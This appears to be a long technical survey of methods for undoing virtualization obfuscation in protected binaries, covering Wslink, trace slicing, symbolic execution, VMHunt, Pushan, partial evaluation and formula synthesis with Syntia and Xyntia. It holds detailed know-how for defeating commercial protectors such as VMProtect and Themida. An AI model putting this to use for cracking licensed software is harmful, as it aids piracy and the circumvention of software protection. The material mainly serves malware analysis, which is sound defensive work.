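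Threaded dispatch makes it important to know the right values. Hrčka gives an example in slides for a talk on the same work. The code loads a number from the address in register edx, combines it with the hexadecimal number 0x123 by exclusive-or, and jumps to the result. If edx is unknown, the destination is a formula and could be anywhere. If edx is 0x96 and the memory at that address holds 0xFEED, the destination is 0xFFCE.

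The fourth inner instruction had a raw formula that was hard to read. It took the value on top of the stack and stored it in a virtual register, but the choice of register depended on an operand and on the contents of two other virtual registers. After that came a branch. The second instruction, however, had set both of those registers to zero. With the zeros filled in, and in a more readable notation than Miasm's, this remains:

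```
slot = (-operand1) xor 0x3038
register[slot] = value on top of the stack
if slot is not operand2:
    register[operand2] = register[operand2] + 8
```

This is already recognisable as a POP into a virtual register. The second operand is the position of the virtual stack pointer, which has to move up by eight bytes unless it is itself the destination. The operands are in the bytecode, which the analyst also has. Filling them in gives four plain assignments:

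```
register[0x12A] = value on top of the stack
register[0x141] = register[0x141] + 8
VPC = VPC + 8
next handler = table entry at offset 0x5A8
```

The branch has disappeared because 0x12A and 0x141 are different registers, which fixes its outcome. The value on the stack correctly stays unknown, because it belongs to the hidden program and may change from run to run. The two registers that held zeros only disguise operands, much like VMProtect's changing key. This technique, called rolling decryption, needs many copies of the same operation, each with its own key, which partly explains why the inner table is so long.

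Doing this by hand for more than 1,000 instructions would have taken too long, so Hrčka wrote a Python script. It treats the decoding registers as known, along with everything the code reads relative to the VPC. While it works through a handler, it leaves the address of the handler table unknown so that the engine can't continue into the next handler. At the end, it fills in the address to find the next handler. It then records the handler's effects on memory, excluding the interpreter's own bookkeeping, clears the values it no longer needs, and adds the next step to a graph organised by VPC.

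The script stops when it can't tell for certain which instruction comes next. According to Hrčka, it can process most of the instructions automatically, but those with complex loops need individual attention. When the script returns to a place it has already visited, it links back to the old entry and ignores any changes the loop has made. This keeps the script from running forever but gives wrong results for an instruction that repeats an unknown number of times.

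The outer interpreter posed a new problem because the fourth instruction it runs can perform several operations, including a push and a pop, depending on its operands. Hrčka therefore ran the script on the outer bytecode, where the operands are known, and treated the inner interpreter's entire memory as known too. The script could then process both layers at once.

| Code processed | Virtual instructions | Machine instructions | Lines of output | Time |
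|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry in the outer table, probably a push | 109 inner | 17,406 | 307 | 11 seconds |
| Fourth outer instruction to run | 425 inner | 71,192 | 1,038 | 28 seconds |
| First block of outer bytecode | 62 outer | 3,536,427 | 192 | 383 seconds |

The last row contains actual malware code. It still had some odd branches, which turned out to test the address of the interpreter's context. Once Hrčka supplied that address, the code was readable. It sets a 28-byte structure called ServiceStatus to zero and prepares a call to the Windows function that registers a service's control handler.

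ESET never deciphered the rest because its researchers found an unprotected Wslink sample and had no reason to continue. That sample contained the same code as the recovered block, which is good evidence that the method works on two nested interpreters, but the evidence covers only one block of 695 bytes.

### Starting from the system calls

Hrčka had to find the VPC, the handler tables and the decoding registers before his script could run. Coogan, Lu and Debray (2011) had tried to do without this information in *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Obfuscated Software*. Because malware can do harm only through system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data), they record a trace, find the system calls in it, work backwards to the instructions that affected the arguments, and discard most of the rest.

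Ordinary slicing doesn't work for this because it includes whatever caused each instruction to run. The dispatcher selects every handler, so the slice will include the dispatcher and, with it, most of the interpreter. Coogan and colleagues therefore start by following only the data. When an instruction loads a value from memory, they look for the instruction that last wrote it and ignore how the program computed the address. One drawback is that they lose the link between a value read from a table and the index used to find it, even if the index came from the user.

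They then add back the conditional jumps. An interpreter may have no visible conditional jump, since it can use the result of a comparison to calculate which table entry to jump through. But the comparison still sets the processor's flags, so they look for jumps whose destination depends on a flag.

They measure success by the share of original instructions that survive and the share of added instructions that the analysis removes. For a small factorial program under VMProtect, the trace shrank from 15,365 instructions to 222, which included 54 of the original 92. Code Virtualizer was much harder to analyze. On a program that computes the MD5 checksum, the analysis kept 93% of the original instructions, but they were scattered among 2.6 million others. The scoring ignores operands and compares only the kind of instruction, so a match in such a long list is weak evidence that the original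 instruction survived.

Coogan and colleagues believe the obfuscator created artificial dependencies. For example, if a program needs the constant 1, Code Virtualizer can read it from a variable that it increments and decrements before each use. Every use then depends on all the earlier ones, so a backward search collects all of them.

In 2015, Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, in *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code*, combined the backward search from a program's outputs with taint analysis forward from its inputs. They tracked taint for each bit, because obfuscated code often mixes bits from different values. Their tool then simplified the trace with rules like those in a compiler. The method doesn't assume that there is an interpreter, and the tool also worked on return-oriented programs, which attackers assemble from fragments of code already on the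 machine.

But simplifying a trace too much can hide what the program computes. Yadegari and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a number n and multiplies the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The input only determines how often the loop repeats, so in a trace with n = 3, every multiplication has known operands and a simplifier can reduce the whole calculation to "write 6". This is correct for that run, but it doesn't show that the program computes factorials. To keep the multiplications in the trace, they simplify an operation only if its operands come from instructions that ran under the same input-dependent conditions.

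They judged the results by comparing control-flow graphs. The similarity of two graphs is

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (total size of both),

where an edit adds or deletes one block or one jump, and the size counts both. They tested eleven programs, most of them malware with available source code (nine in the case of Themida), and got these averages:

| Product | Protected vs. original | Recovered vs. original |
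|---|---|---|
| Code Virtualizer | 23.0% | 86.6% |
| EXECryptor | 8.7% | 86.4% |
| Themida | 7.6% | 85.1% |
| VMProtect | 16.9% | 81.2% |

In four further programs with two or three nested interpreters, similarity was between 81% and 88%. Coogan's tool scored much lower when Yadegari and colleagues compared the two tools. But the measure covers only the graph's shape. Two graphs can match perfectly while the code in their blocks computes different things, so a high score doesn't show that the recovered program is correct.

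### Recompiling twenty hash functions

In *Symbolic deobfuscation* (2018), Salwan, Bardin and Potet aim to produce a program that runs. They treat a trace of protected code as a mixture of the hidden program's instructions and the interpreter's. To separate the two, an analyst identifies the input by hand, and taint analysis marks every instruction the input affects. The tool turns the marked instructions into a formula and replaces everything else with the values that appeared during the run.

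One example is a function that computes (1 + 2) × (x + (6 xor 3)). Only x comes from the user, so the tool reduces this to 3 × (x + 5). The tool removes the interpreter's work in the same way, because fetching an opcode and finding its handler normally don't depend on x.

This gives a formula for one path. To find another, a solver looks for an input that changes the outcome of one of the recorded conditions, and the tool runs the program again on that input. The tool then combines the paths into a tree, with an "if" wherever two paths split, and passes the tree to LLVM, a set of compiler components. LLVM optimizes the code, merges some of the duplicated parts, and produces a new executable.

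The main test used 20 hash functions, which turn an input into a scrambled number. Ten were well known, such as MD5, and ten came from a public challenge by the makers of Tigress. Protecting each function with 46 Tigress settings produced 920 programs. The settings covered different dispatchers, duplicated opcodes, fake functions and nested interpreters.

A recovered program had to be correct and about as short as the original. To check correctness, they ran the protected and recovered versions on 4,000 whole numbers: the 1,000 smallest, the 1,000 largest and 2,000 random ones. All 920 programs passed, and the researchers also inspected 50 by hand. The average sizes were:

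| | Original | Protected | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the file | 196 | 1,205 | 119 |
| Instructions executed | 726 | 229,168 | 143 |

The recovered programs are on average shorter than the originals because the tool calculates in advance anything that doesn't depend on the input. For a given hash function, the recovered program has the same length whichever protection was used. A complicated dispatcher makes the trace longer, but the tool removes it because it doesn't depend on the input.

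The protections did affect the analysis time, which grew in proportion to the length of the trace. About 80% of the programs took less than five seconds. The slowest, MD5 inside two interpreters, took an hour and ten minutes for 48 million instructions. Three levels of nesting were too much for the researchers' laptop, so they had to rent a larger machine. A software maker could nest interpreters as a defence, but three levels made MD5 run 6,800 times slower.

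The Tigress challenge consists of 35 protected programs in seven groups of five. Only the easiest group had a published solution before Salwan and colleagues solved five groups, 25 programs in all. In the hardest case, their tool reduced 140 million executed instructions to 320 in a little over two hours. The programs in the other two groups generate new machine code as they run, which the tool doesn't support.

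These are excellent results, but for a very narrow class of program. Each of the 20 functions has only one or two paths. With so few, 4,000 tests are convincing, but they would say much less about a program with thousands of paths, some of which only a rare input would reach. Salwan and colleagues themselves say that their tool is complete only for programs with a small number of paths, which they put at less than about 100. It also requires that no memory address depends on the input. Loops that repeat a fixed number of times come back as long stretches of repeated code, and loops whose length depends on the user are left for future work. (Sudhir and colleagues compared this tool with their own, Pushan, in 2026.)

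Kochberger, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about the whole field in *SoK*, after testing the available tools against current obfuscators. They found that automatic recovery was possible in specific scenarios, but that the tools still had clear limitations.

### Finding the protected code in a full-sized program

In a hash function made for testing, the analyst knows which code is protected. In a real program the analyst has to find it, and the program may run millions of ordinary instructions and enter the interpreter only for a licence check. *VMHunt* (Xu, Ming and colleagues, 2018) finds the borders of the protected part by looking for the places where the program saves and restores its registers.

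Obfuscators hide these borders by scattering the register saves and restores among junk instructions. VMHunt rewrites all data-moving instructions in one standard form, removes the redundant ones, and groups the remaining saves wherever their order doesn't matter. A group that covers every register counts as a possible entrance, and the tool finds possible exits in the same way. It then pairs entrances with exits at the same stack depth, since the stack has to be back at its old height when the interpreter finishes. It also requires a jump, call or return immediately after each entrance and exit.

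Ordinary functions sometimes save all the registers too. In a protected copy of the search program grep, VMHunt found seven candidates, but only two were virtualized code. To tell them apart, it works backwards from the values each candidate passes to the rest of the program and counts the instructions that contributed to them. At least 92% of the instructions contributed in the five ordinary candidates, compared with less than 1% in the two virtualized ones, because nearly all the others belonged to the interpreter. Keeping only the code inside the borders cut the trace from about 1.07 million instructions to 299,186, and working backwards cut it to 1,613.

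VMHunt then runs these instructions symbolically. Its engine can treat part of a register as unknown and the rest as known, which keeps formulas short when an obfuscator shuffles individual bits. Xu and colleagues also ran the unprotected versions of grep and five other open-source programs, and used a solver to confirm that each program's protected and unprotected formulas were equal. This check is much stronger than comparing graph shapes, but it covers only the path that ran.

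One real sample was a piece of ransomware called "tears", which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. The trace had 2.66 million instructions, and VMHunt reduced the virtualized part to 1,074. They generate the 128-bit key from t, the time at which the ransomware started, by joining four 32-bit numbers:

- t xor 0xABCD1234
- t shifted left by four bits
- t and 0xDEADBEEF
- t + 1

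Anyone who knows the starting time can calculate the key. The protection had disguised even the "+ 1" as ten additions and subtractions of constants that together add 1.

VMHunt can't find a border if someone virtualizes an entire program, but this is rare because it makes software slow and unreliable. Decoys are a more practical problem, and they misled VMHunt in Li and colleagues' tests on the tiger machine.

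### Operations, branches and inputs

All the symbolic methods need an exact rule for every operation in the target, and a single wrong rule makes the formula wrong. Miasm and Triton, the engine Salwan and colleagues used, have such rules for ordinary processor instructions, so an analyst doesn't need to know the invented instruction set in advance. The solver must also be able to reason about the operations. Salwan and colleagues list heavy floating-point arithmetic among the things their tool couldn't handle. Neural networks consist largely of such arithmetic, though people have also applied solvers to a network's weights.

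Symbolic execution requires that few branches depend on the input, because otherwise there are too many paths to explore. The interpreter's decisions must also be separable from the input. Wslink met this second condition because the bytecode and the decoding registers had known values, so Hrčka could nearly always calculate the next handler. Salwan and colleagues point out that an obfuscator could attack their tool by letting the user's input affect the virtual program counter (VPC). The taint would then spread to the dispatcher, and the tool would have to keep the parts it normally removes and treat them as unknowns.

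The trace methods also need inputs that reach the behaviour of interest, because a trace shows only one path. Coogan's tool and VMHunt recover only what ran. Yadegari's and Salwan's tools can use a solver to find an input that takes a different branch, and removing the obfuscation first makes this easier. Yadegari and colleagues found that their solver often ran out of time or memory on conditions from the original trace, but could solve the conditions from the simplified trace.

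Even then, Salwan and colleagues expect the solver to fail on some conditions, such as those that depend on a hash. If a program does something only when hash(x) equals 0x1234, the trace will contain the comparison, so the analyst will know that another branch exists. But to find an input that reaches that branch, the solver would have to invert the hash function.

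## Pushan: recovering every branch of the hidden program

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it might recover the code behind a hash check even if no one can find an input that reaches that code. It is less precise, because its results must hold for every possible run. In 2012 Kinder explained why ordinary static analysis fails on virtualized code and proposed a fix. Pushan, a tool published in March 2026, applies that fix to commercial obfuscators.

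### How the bounds on y dissolve

For each line of code, interval analysis records the smallest and largest value that each variable can have. Where two paths meet, it merges each variable's two intervals into one that covers both.

On the unprotected version of Kinder's five-line program, this gives an exact result. The interval for y is [10, 10] after the first line, then [11, 11], then [12, 12]. If x is positive, another addition changes it to [13, 13]. Otherwise it stays at [12, 12]. The two paths meet at the call, where the merged interval is [12, 13]. The outside function can receive only 12 or 13, so the interval contains no extra values.

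In the protected version, every instruction of the hidden program passes through the top of the interpreter's loop, and the analysis has only one record for that line. It starts with y at 0, the initial content of slot 1, and merges in a new state each time the loop comes round:

| Merged so far | VPC at the top of the loop | y at the top of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| After y = 10 | [0, 3] | [0, 10] |
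| After the first addition | [0, 5] | [0, 11] |

The record is already vague, and it becomes much less precise on the next pass. The opcode for "add one", 03, is at positions 3 and 5, so the analysis narrows the VPC to [3, 5] when it enters that handler. This range includes 4 because an interval can't skip values. The handler reads its operand from the next position, which could now be 4, 5 or 6, where the bytecode holds 01, 03 and 01. The analysis therefore puts the operand in [1, 3] and concludes that the handler may have added 1 to slot 1 (y), slot 2 (the constant 10) or slot 3 (the jump distance).

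Because the jump distance is uncertain, the analysis can't determine where the conditional jump lands or which numbers in the bytecode are opcodes. It also keeps finding that the addition handler might run again, and each extra pass raises the upper bounds on y and the two constants, so it never reaches a useful bound on y.

Kinder calls this effect domain flattening. Ordinary code has a separate location for each instruction, so one record per location is usually enough. An interpreter runs all the hidden instructions through the same few locations, so a record there has to be true of the entire hidden program. The result is still correct, since it covers everything that can happen, but it is far too broad to be useful.

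### One record for each VPC value

The repair is to keep a separate record for each pair of a location and a VPC value, and to merge two states only if both match. On the same bytecode, the analysis then gives these intervals for y:

| VPC | Instruction | y before | y after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 10 | [0, 0] | [10, 10] |
| 3 | add 1 | [10, 10] | [11, 11] |
| 5 | add 1 | [11, 11] | [12, 12] |
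| 7 | jump to 12 if x is zero or less | [12, 12] | [12, 12] |
| 10 | add 1 | [12, 12] | [13, 13] |
| 12 | call with y | [12, 13] | [12, 13] |

Position 12 is the only one the hidden program can reach in two ways, from the jump at 7 and from the addition at 10. It is also the only place where the analysis merges different values of y, again getting [12, 13].

Kinder added what he calls VPC sensitivity to a static analyzer for machine code and tried it on a virtualized program that prints the nth Fibonacci number. The analyzer tracks up to k distinct values for each variable and treats the variable as unknown beyond that. With VPC sensitivity, it found k + 2 of the numbers the program could print at every k he tried. Without it, the analyzer found none for k below 60 and timed out after five minutes for k between 30 and 68. At k = 70 it found 32 numbers, compared with 72 for the VPC-sensitive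 version. That 32-number analysis was also unsound, because the analyzer couldn't resolve some writes to memory, which might have changed the program itself.

This was one small program from a research obfuscator, and the method must be given the location of the interpreter's VPC. The output was only a list of possible arguments to a function call, not a program that an analyst could read.

### Building the graph

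Sudhir and colleagues built Pushan to produce that program. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still left branch recovery to future work in their trace-based tool. Pushan builds the control-flow graph directly, without a trace, by emulating the protected code from its entry point. It uses known numbers where it has them and named unknowns for whatever the user or the environment supplies.

Pushan first has to find the VPC. Themida and Tigress keep theirs in one place, which Pushan identifies by a telltale event, such as the first time the code loads data from an unusual section of the file. VMProtect moves its VPC between registers, so Pushan looks for it again at the start of every block. It searches for a register whose value points into a region of random-looking data and moves steadily up or down through it. These heuristics are tuned to three products, but they rely on properties common to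 most interpreters.

Pushan then labels each block it reaches with the pair (block address, VPC). In the toy interpreter, the single "add one" handler would become three nodes in the graph, with VPC values 3, 5 and 10. If emulation reaches a pair that already has a node, Pushan draws an edge to that node and stops following that path. In each round of exploration, it therefore emulates each pair at most once, however many paths lead there. Thirty yes-or-no tests in a row create about a billion paths but add only about thirty branching points to the graph.

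At every branch, Pushan has to determine where control can go next. Obfuscators make this harder with opaque predicates, conditions that look variable but always have the same outcome, and by computing jump destinations through long formulas. One formula in the paper contains the test

~(5 + ~input) = 0,

where ~ inverts every bit. The left side works out to input − 5, so this is a disguised way of checking whether the input is 5. The destination has one value if it is and another if it isn't. Pushan passes the formula to a solver, which lists the values it can take, and draws an edge for each one. For an opaque predicate, the solver finds only one possible outcome, and Pushan deletes the other branch.

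In both cases the solver receives the formula alone. Salwan's tool and others like it would also have sent the path condition.

### Loops and disagreeing values

Emulating each block once causes a problem with loops. Suppose the hidden program counts a variable i from 0 to 9. On the first visit i is 0, so the test for leaving the loop is false, and Pushan deletes the exit as if it were an opaque branch.

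Pushan corrects this where paths meet. When the end of the loop jumps back to the start, i is 1 in the arriving state and 0 in the stored one. Pushan replaces the two values with an unrestricted unknown, called TOP, and records where it did so. Sudhir and colleagues call this step symbolization. In the next round of emulation, i is unknown at that point, so the test can go either way and the exit appears in the graph. The rounds continue until no more values need replacing.

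Symbolizing the VPC would ruin the analysis. Labelling the blocks by VPC prevents this, because two states merge only if they have the same VPC. Their VPC values therefore never conflict, and the unknowns mostly replace the hidden program's own variables.

Pushan's records are less precise than Kinder's. At position 12 of the toy bytecode, where y is either 12 or 13, interval analysis records [12, 13] and Pushan records no value for y. But no jump depends on y, so the loss doesn't affect the graph, and a reader of the recovered code can still see the additions that produce 12 and 13.

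### The hash condition

One of the test programs takes a number n and prints "Correct!" if n has the right hash:

```
hash = 0
while n is not 0:
    hash = 33 * hash + (last digit of n)
    hash = hash xor (hash shifted right by 3 bits)
    remove the last digit of n
if hash is 226292709949525: print "Correct!"
otherwise: print "Wrong!"
```

The right answer is 4294967295. A trace tool needs an input that satisfies the condition to reach the first message. Sudhir and colleagues tried to find one by using the symbolic engine angr and the solver Z3 on the unobfuscated program, but had no answer after three hours.

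Pushan reaches the same comparison with much less information. The variable hash is 0 when the loop starts and has a different value on the next pass, so Pushan has replaced it with an unknown. The solver only has to determine whether an unrestricted number can equal 226292709949525 and whether it can differ from it. Both are possible, so both messages appear in the graph. The original problem was hard because the hash was linked to the digits of n, and Pushan has discarded that link.

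Pushan therefore can't supply the input or determine whether one exists. If the programmer had chosen a target that no number hashes to, the graph would still show a path to "Correct!". For malware analysis, it is better to include a branch that never runs, which wastes some reading time, than to miss one that might contain the attack.

### From the graph to C code

The first graph still repeats the interpreter's work for every hidden instruction. Pushan treats the bytecode region as read-only and replaces each load from it with the number stored there. Most of the code that decodes operands and looks up handlers then computes values that nothing uses, so Pushan deletes it. It also combines successive arithmetic operations on the same register and removes values that the code writes to the stack only to read straight back.

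Some of Pushan's rules apply to a single product. Themida, for instance, splits every conditional jump into two parts. The first tests the condition and stores the result in a global variable, and the second checks that variable and jumps. Pushan has a rule to simplify the pair.

A decompiler then turns the graph into C-like code. It had to be modified because obfuscated code breaks assumptions that decompilers normally make, such as that the stack pointer moves by plain addition and subtraction. Protected code may instead compute rsp − 0x18 as not(not(rsp) + 0x18).

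### Results on commercial obfuscators

Sudhir and colleagues protected fourteen functions with both VMProtect 3.5.0 and Themida 3.1.1.0, which gave them 28 files. The functions came from malware, well-known open-source libraries and small programs written for the test. Pushan recovered the exact control-flow graph in 17 of the 28. These five show the range:

| Function | Original instructions | Under VMProtect | Under Themida | Graph similarity, VMProtect | Graph similarity, Themida |
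|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from a compressed file (zlib) | 188 | 302,697 | 669,613 | 100% | 100% |
| Decompressing image data (libpng) | 274 | 378,108 | 1,027,454 | 69% | 47% |
| Spreading the Blaster worm | 140 | 99,389 | 773,785 | 92% | 100% |
| Building a Huffman code | 205 | 106,001 | 851,284 | 82% | 92% |
| The hash example | 51 | 59,976 | 273,381 | 100% | 100% |

The paper attributes the low libpng scores to Pushan's aggressive removal of blocks that do nothing. Most of the other inexact graphs retain a few redundant branches. Still, 47% is a poor match and doesn't fit the paper's description of the inexact results as highly similar.

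The team wrote a new similarity measure for these comparisons because the one Yadegari and colleagues had used sometimes reported differences between identical graphs. On 491 pairs of functions from an earlier study, the new measure gave the exact distance for 79% and the old one for 7%. When the team rescored the graphs that Yadegari's group had released, the best reached 53%, although the 2015 paper had reported averages above 80% with the old measure. Only some of the graphs from the 2015 paper are public, and part of its tool is not, so nobody has run the two tools side by side.

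Like the older scores, these compare only graphs. The team ran the recovered code against the original only for Tigress programs, and reports no such test for the 28 commercial files.

### Results on Tigress

The Tigress set consisted of 1,000 randomly generated hash functions, each protected in one of three ways. Pushan finished 988 of them and recovered the exact graph for 982. The researchers then ran each recovered program on 100 inputs and compared its outputs with the original's. All 100 outputs matched for 956 programs, so at least 26 programs had an exact graph but didn't pass the tests.

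On the same programs, Salwan's tool finished 647 within three days and matched the original graph in 68 of them. Pushan matched 643 of those 647. The gap exaggerates how badly Salwan's tool did, because when it writes out a loop as repeated code, the result can compute the right answer without matching the original graph.

Pushan is slow. The average Tigress program took between four and eight hours, depending on the protection, and the Huffman function under Themida took about ten. Pushan spends most of its time on solver queries that reduce disguised expressions to constants, and it needs another round of emulation for each loop with a constant number of iterations.

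The team also tried five hacking-competition programs with custom interpreters. They had to identify the VPC by hand, but Pushan recovered all five programs, judging by published solutions and the order of calls to outside functions. One program checked a secret text four characters at a time, and the pieces appeared in the decompiled code as plain constants. The first was 1885566054, or "pctf" stored as a number.

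### The sample from VirusTotal

Sudhir and colleagues took a real case, a file protected with VMProtect that had been on the malware-scanning site VirusTotal since 2018. Of 72 antivirus engines, 28 classed it as malicious. Its unprotected code showed that it used a virtualized function to decrypt a script, but nobody could tell whether the function did anything else.

Pushan took 85 minutes and produced 476 lines of C-like code, which contained two loops of integer arithmetic and no further malicious behaviour. The researchers asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to shorten this code without changing what it did. The model returned about 30 lines and described the function as a wrapper around a random number generator. The researchers used the shorter version to extract the script and found that the file was a crack for pirated software. The script patched DiskGenius, a commercial disk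 utility, possibly to get past its licence check.

The 30-line version is weaker evidence than the 476-line version because the paper reports no proof that the two are equivalent. At one point the model's code assigns a variable to itself, with a comment giving the model's judgement that the disguised steps there cancel out. The successful extraction supports the short version, but the finding that the function hides nothing else depends on the longer one, which covers every branch Pushan found.

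### Attacks and exclusions

Sudhir and colleagues describe a possible attack on their own method. An obfuscator could add fake control flow that merges different values where the real program has a constant. Pushan would replace the constant with an unknown, and the graph could then gain false branches or lose real ones. Sudhir and colleagues suggest storing each value with the path it came from so that a later step could separate them, but Pushan doesn't do this yet.

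Pushan also does little to simplify arithmetic that an obfuscator has mixed with bit operations, so a recovered function can have clean control flow but unreadable formulas. It needs a file that is already unpacked, and the team switched off every protection except virtualization in the two commercial products. The team could not buy a newer version of VMProtect for compliance reasons, and Themida has also changed since the version they tested. Oreans' *Themida [3.2.6.0]* (2026) lists changes as recent as August.

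### Turning an interpreter back into a program

Compilers have used Pushan's central simplification for decades, under the names specialization and partial evaluation. Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, introduces it with a function of two variables:

f(x, y) = x(x·x + x + y + 1) + y·y

If x is always 1, everything that involves only x can be calculated once and for all, which leaves

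f(1, y) = 1·(3 + y) + y·y.

The new function has one variable and needs fewer steps, and it gives the same results as the old one with x = 1. An interpreter is also a function of two variables, the program it runs and that program's input. Fixing the program gives

compiled(input) = interpreter(program, input).

The left side takes only the input and does what the program does, so it is a compiled version of the program. This is the first Futamura projection.

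Kinder's toy shows what the projection does to bytecode. A specializer makes a copy of the right handler for each VPC value and fills in the numbers that the handler would have read:

```
 0:  slot 1 = slot 2
 3:  slot 1 = slot 1 + 1
 5:  slot 1 = slot 1 + 1
 7:  if slot 0 is zero or less, go to 12
10:  slot 1 = slot 1 + 1
12:  call the outside function with slot 1
14:  stop
```

The loop, the dispatcher and the bytecode are gone. Slot 2 always holds 10, so an ordinary optimizer can then combine the first three lines into "slot 1 = 12". The result is correct but has two fewer lines than the programmer wrote, so specialization recovers what the program does but may not recover its original code.

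An interpreter bundled with its bytecode, which is what an obfuscator ships, would also satisfy the equation. *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation* (Fallin and Bernstein, 2024) therefore adds the condition that the specialized program must no longer read the bytecode or use it to determine what runs next.

The tool weval, built to speed up ordinary interpreters, also has to deal with domain flattening. A standard optimizer can specialize an interpreter for a program with one instruction. With two instructions, the program counter has two values at the top of the loop, so the optimizer merges them into "not constant" and leaves the interpreter unchanged. To avoid this, weval makes a separate copy of each block for each value of the program counter. Futamura's algorithm already worked in a similar way. It recorded each branch together with the values known on entry and linked back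 to the existing copy if the same combination came up again, so a loop in the hidden program comes out as a loop. If the values never repeat, the algorithm can go on making copies forever.

With weval, Fallin and Bernstein made the JavaScript interpreter in Mozilla's SpiderMonkey engine run 2.17 times as fast on average. Three hours of work made a Lua interpreter run 1.84 times as fast. So specialization works on large interpreters in everyday use. But the developers of these interpreters can add a line of code that marks the program counter variable for weval, while an analyst of protected software has to find that variable without the developers' help.

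Analysts now use standard compiler tools for the rest. Secret Club's *Striga* (2026) shows how to translate machine code into the LLVM compiler's notation and simplify it with LLVM's optimizer. In one example, a function of six machine instructions copies its input to the stack, reads it back and returns it. After optimization, the function just returns its input. In May 2026, Back Engineering Labs published a static method for Themida and Code Virtualizer. The company says the method should work on nearly every obfuscator of this kind with minor modifications.

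### When specialization works

Pushan and weval both depend on a VPC that someone can locate. At each point in the interpreter, some value has to identify the current position in the hidden program, though it doesn't have to stay in one register. If two positions shared a value, the analysis would merge them and domain flattening would return. The possible next positions also have to form a list that a tool can work through, such as the two that can follow a conditional jump. Fallin and Bernstein's weval can handle a jump with many destinations if the interpreter's author states the range, but it can't handle an instruction that computes an arbitrary position while the program runs.

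The bytecode and any other data that determines which path the hidden program takes must stay fixed during the run. In the toy example, the jump distance is in slot 3 of a list that the program can write to, so a specializer can treat it as 5 only after establishing that nothing changes that slot. Ordinary interval analysis failed at this step. A program that rewrites its own bytecode in response to input violates the requirement, but encryption alone doesn't, because a tool can calculate the decryption in advance if the key doesn't depend on the input.

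Finally, every simplification has to preserve the program's meaning, including side effects like the one that spoiled Rolles's stack adjustment. Processor flags are another source of errors. The official description of x86 leaves one flag undefined after an exclusive-or. Secret Club notes that the flag's actual value can differ between processor models, which a program can exploit to detect emulation. Striga uses a marked placeholder for the value instead of guessing it. A tool that guesses will usually be right, but a reader can't tell from the recovered program when it is wrong.

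## Syntia and Loki: inferring instructions from inputs and outputs

Pushan can recover every branch of a function and still leave its arithmetic unreadable. One common cause is mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA), which rewrites a simple formula as an equivalent tangle of ordinary arithmetic and bit operations. Menguy, Bardin and colleagues (2021), in *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation*, give this example:

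2·(x or 2y) − (x xor 2y) − y

The expression 2(x or 2y) − (x xor 2y) − y equals x + y. For any two numbers a and b, a bit that is 1 in only one of them is 1 in both "a or b" and "a xor b", while a bit that is 1 in both numbers is 1 only in "a or b". So 2(a or b) − (a xor b) counts each unshared bit once and each shared bit twice, as addition does, and therefore equals a + b. Substituting x for a and 2y for b gives x + 2y, and subtracting y leaves x + y.

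An analyst who doesn't know this identity can still run the code on a few inputs and look for a short formula that gives the same results:

| x | y | Output of the code | x + y | x or y | x xor y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first three rows are the samples that Menguy and colleagues use to illustrate the method. All three candidate formulas fit these samples, but only x + y also fits the fourth row. More samples eliminate more wrong formulas, but a formula that fits every sample may still be wrong on an untested input.

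### How Syntia searches

Program synthesis means finding a program that meets a given specification, and here the only specification is the behaviour of the protected code. *Sciduction* (2012) proposed rebuilding fragments of malware this way. *Syntia* (Blazytko, Contag and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to the handlers of commercial obfuscators.

Syntia records a trace and cuts it wherever the code jumps to a computed address, which in a threaded interpreter separates one handler from the next. In each piece, the inputs are the registers and memory locations that the code reads before writing to them, and the outputs are the last values it writes. Syntia runs each piece in an emulator, usually on 20 to 50 sets of random inputs, and then looks for a formula for each output separately.

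Syntia searches for a formula using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. The search starts with a single blank, and each step fills a blank with a variable, a constant or an operation whose operands are new blanks. To judge an unfinished formula, Syntia fills the remaining blanks at random and measures how close the completed formula's output is to the recorded output.

Blazytko and colleagues illustrate this with three-bit numbers. The inputs a and b are both 2, and the output is 4, or 100 in binary. A random completion of "blank + blank" is a + (b + b), which gives 6, or 110. A random completion of "blank · blank" is (a + a)·(b·a), which gives 16 and wraps round to 000. Both results differ from 100 in one bit, but only 110 has the same number of leading zeros. Averaging these two measures gives addition a score of 0.835 and multiplication 0.335, so the search spends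 more time on addition. The full tool averages six such measures.

The first test used 500 random formulas that Tigress had disguised with MBA. Syntia found 448 of them in one run and 489 after several more, taking about four seconds per formula. It also identified 190 of 196 handlers in VMProtect on the first run and 34 of 36 in Themida. VMProtect had up to twelve copies of the same handler, but this duplication doesn't hinder Syntia because it analyses only the handlers' behaviour.

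These high rates count only arithmetic and logical handlers. In the VMProtect trace, the handlers that Syntia explained made up 19.7% of handler runs. Most of the rest moved values on the stack or implemented control flow. An analyst can therefore use Syntia to learn that a handler adds two numbers, but needs another method to recover the hidden program's branches.

### Xyntia and a harder test

Menguy and colleagues found that only 216 of the 500 formulas differed by more than variable names. They built a new set of 1,110 formulas with two to six inputs. Syntia found 34.5% of these with a limit of 60 seconds per formula, and 42.3% with ten minutes.

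They trace the problem to the random completions. The same unfinished formula can score very well or very badly depending on how its blanks are randomly filled, so the score is a poor guide. Of the 341 formulas Syntia found in one test, only 34 came from the branches it had rated most promising. It found the others mostly by trying one possibility after another.

Their own tool, Xyntia, works only with complete formulas. It changes a randomly chosen part, keeps the change if the outputs get closer to the recorded ones, and goes back to the best formula so far when it gets stuck. Within 60 seconds it found a formula that fitted all 100 samples for 95.5% of the test set. A solver proved the formula correct for 90.6% of the test set. For another 1.3%, the formula was wrong even though it fitted every sample, and the solver couldn't decide the remaining 3.6% within ten seconds.

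The researchers could make this check because they had the original formulas. A malware analyst has only the protected code, and would have to use the solver to check whether x + y equals the entire obfuscated expression, which MBA makes difficult.

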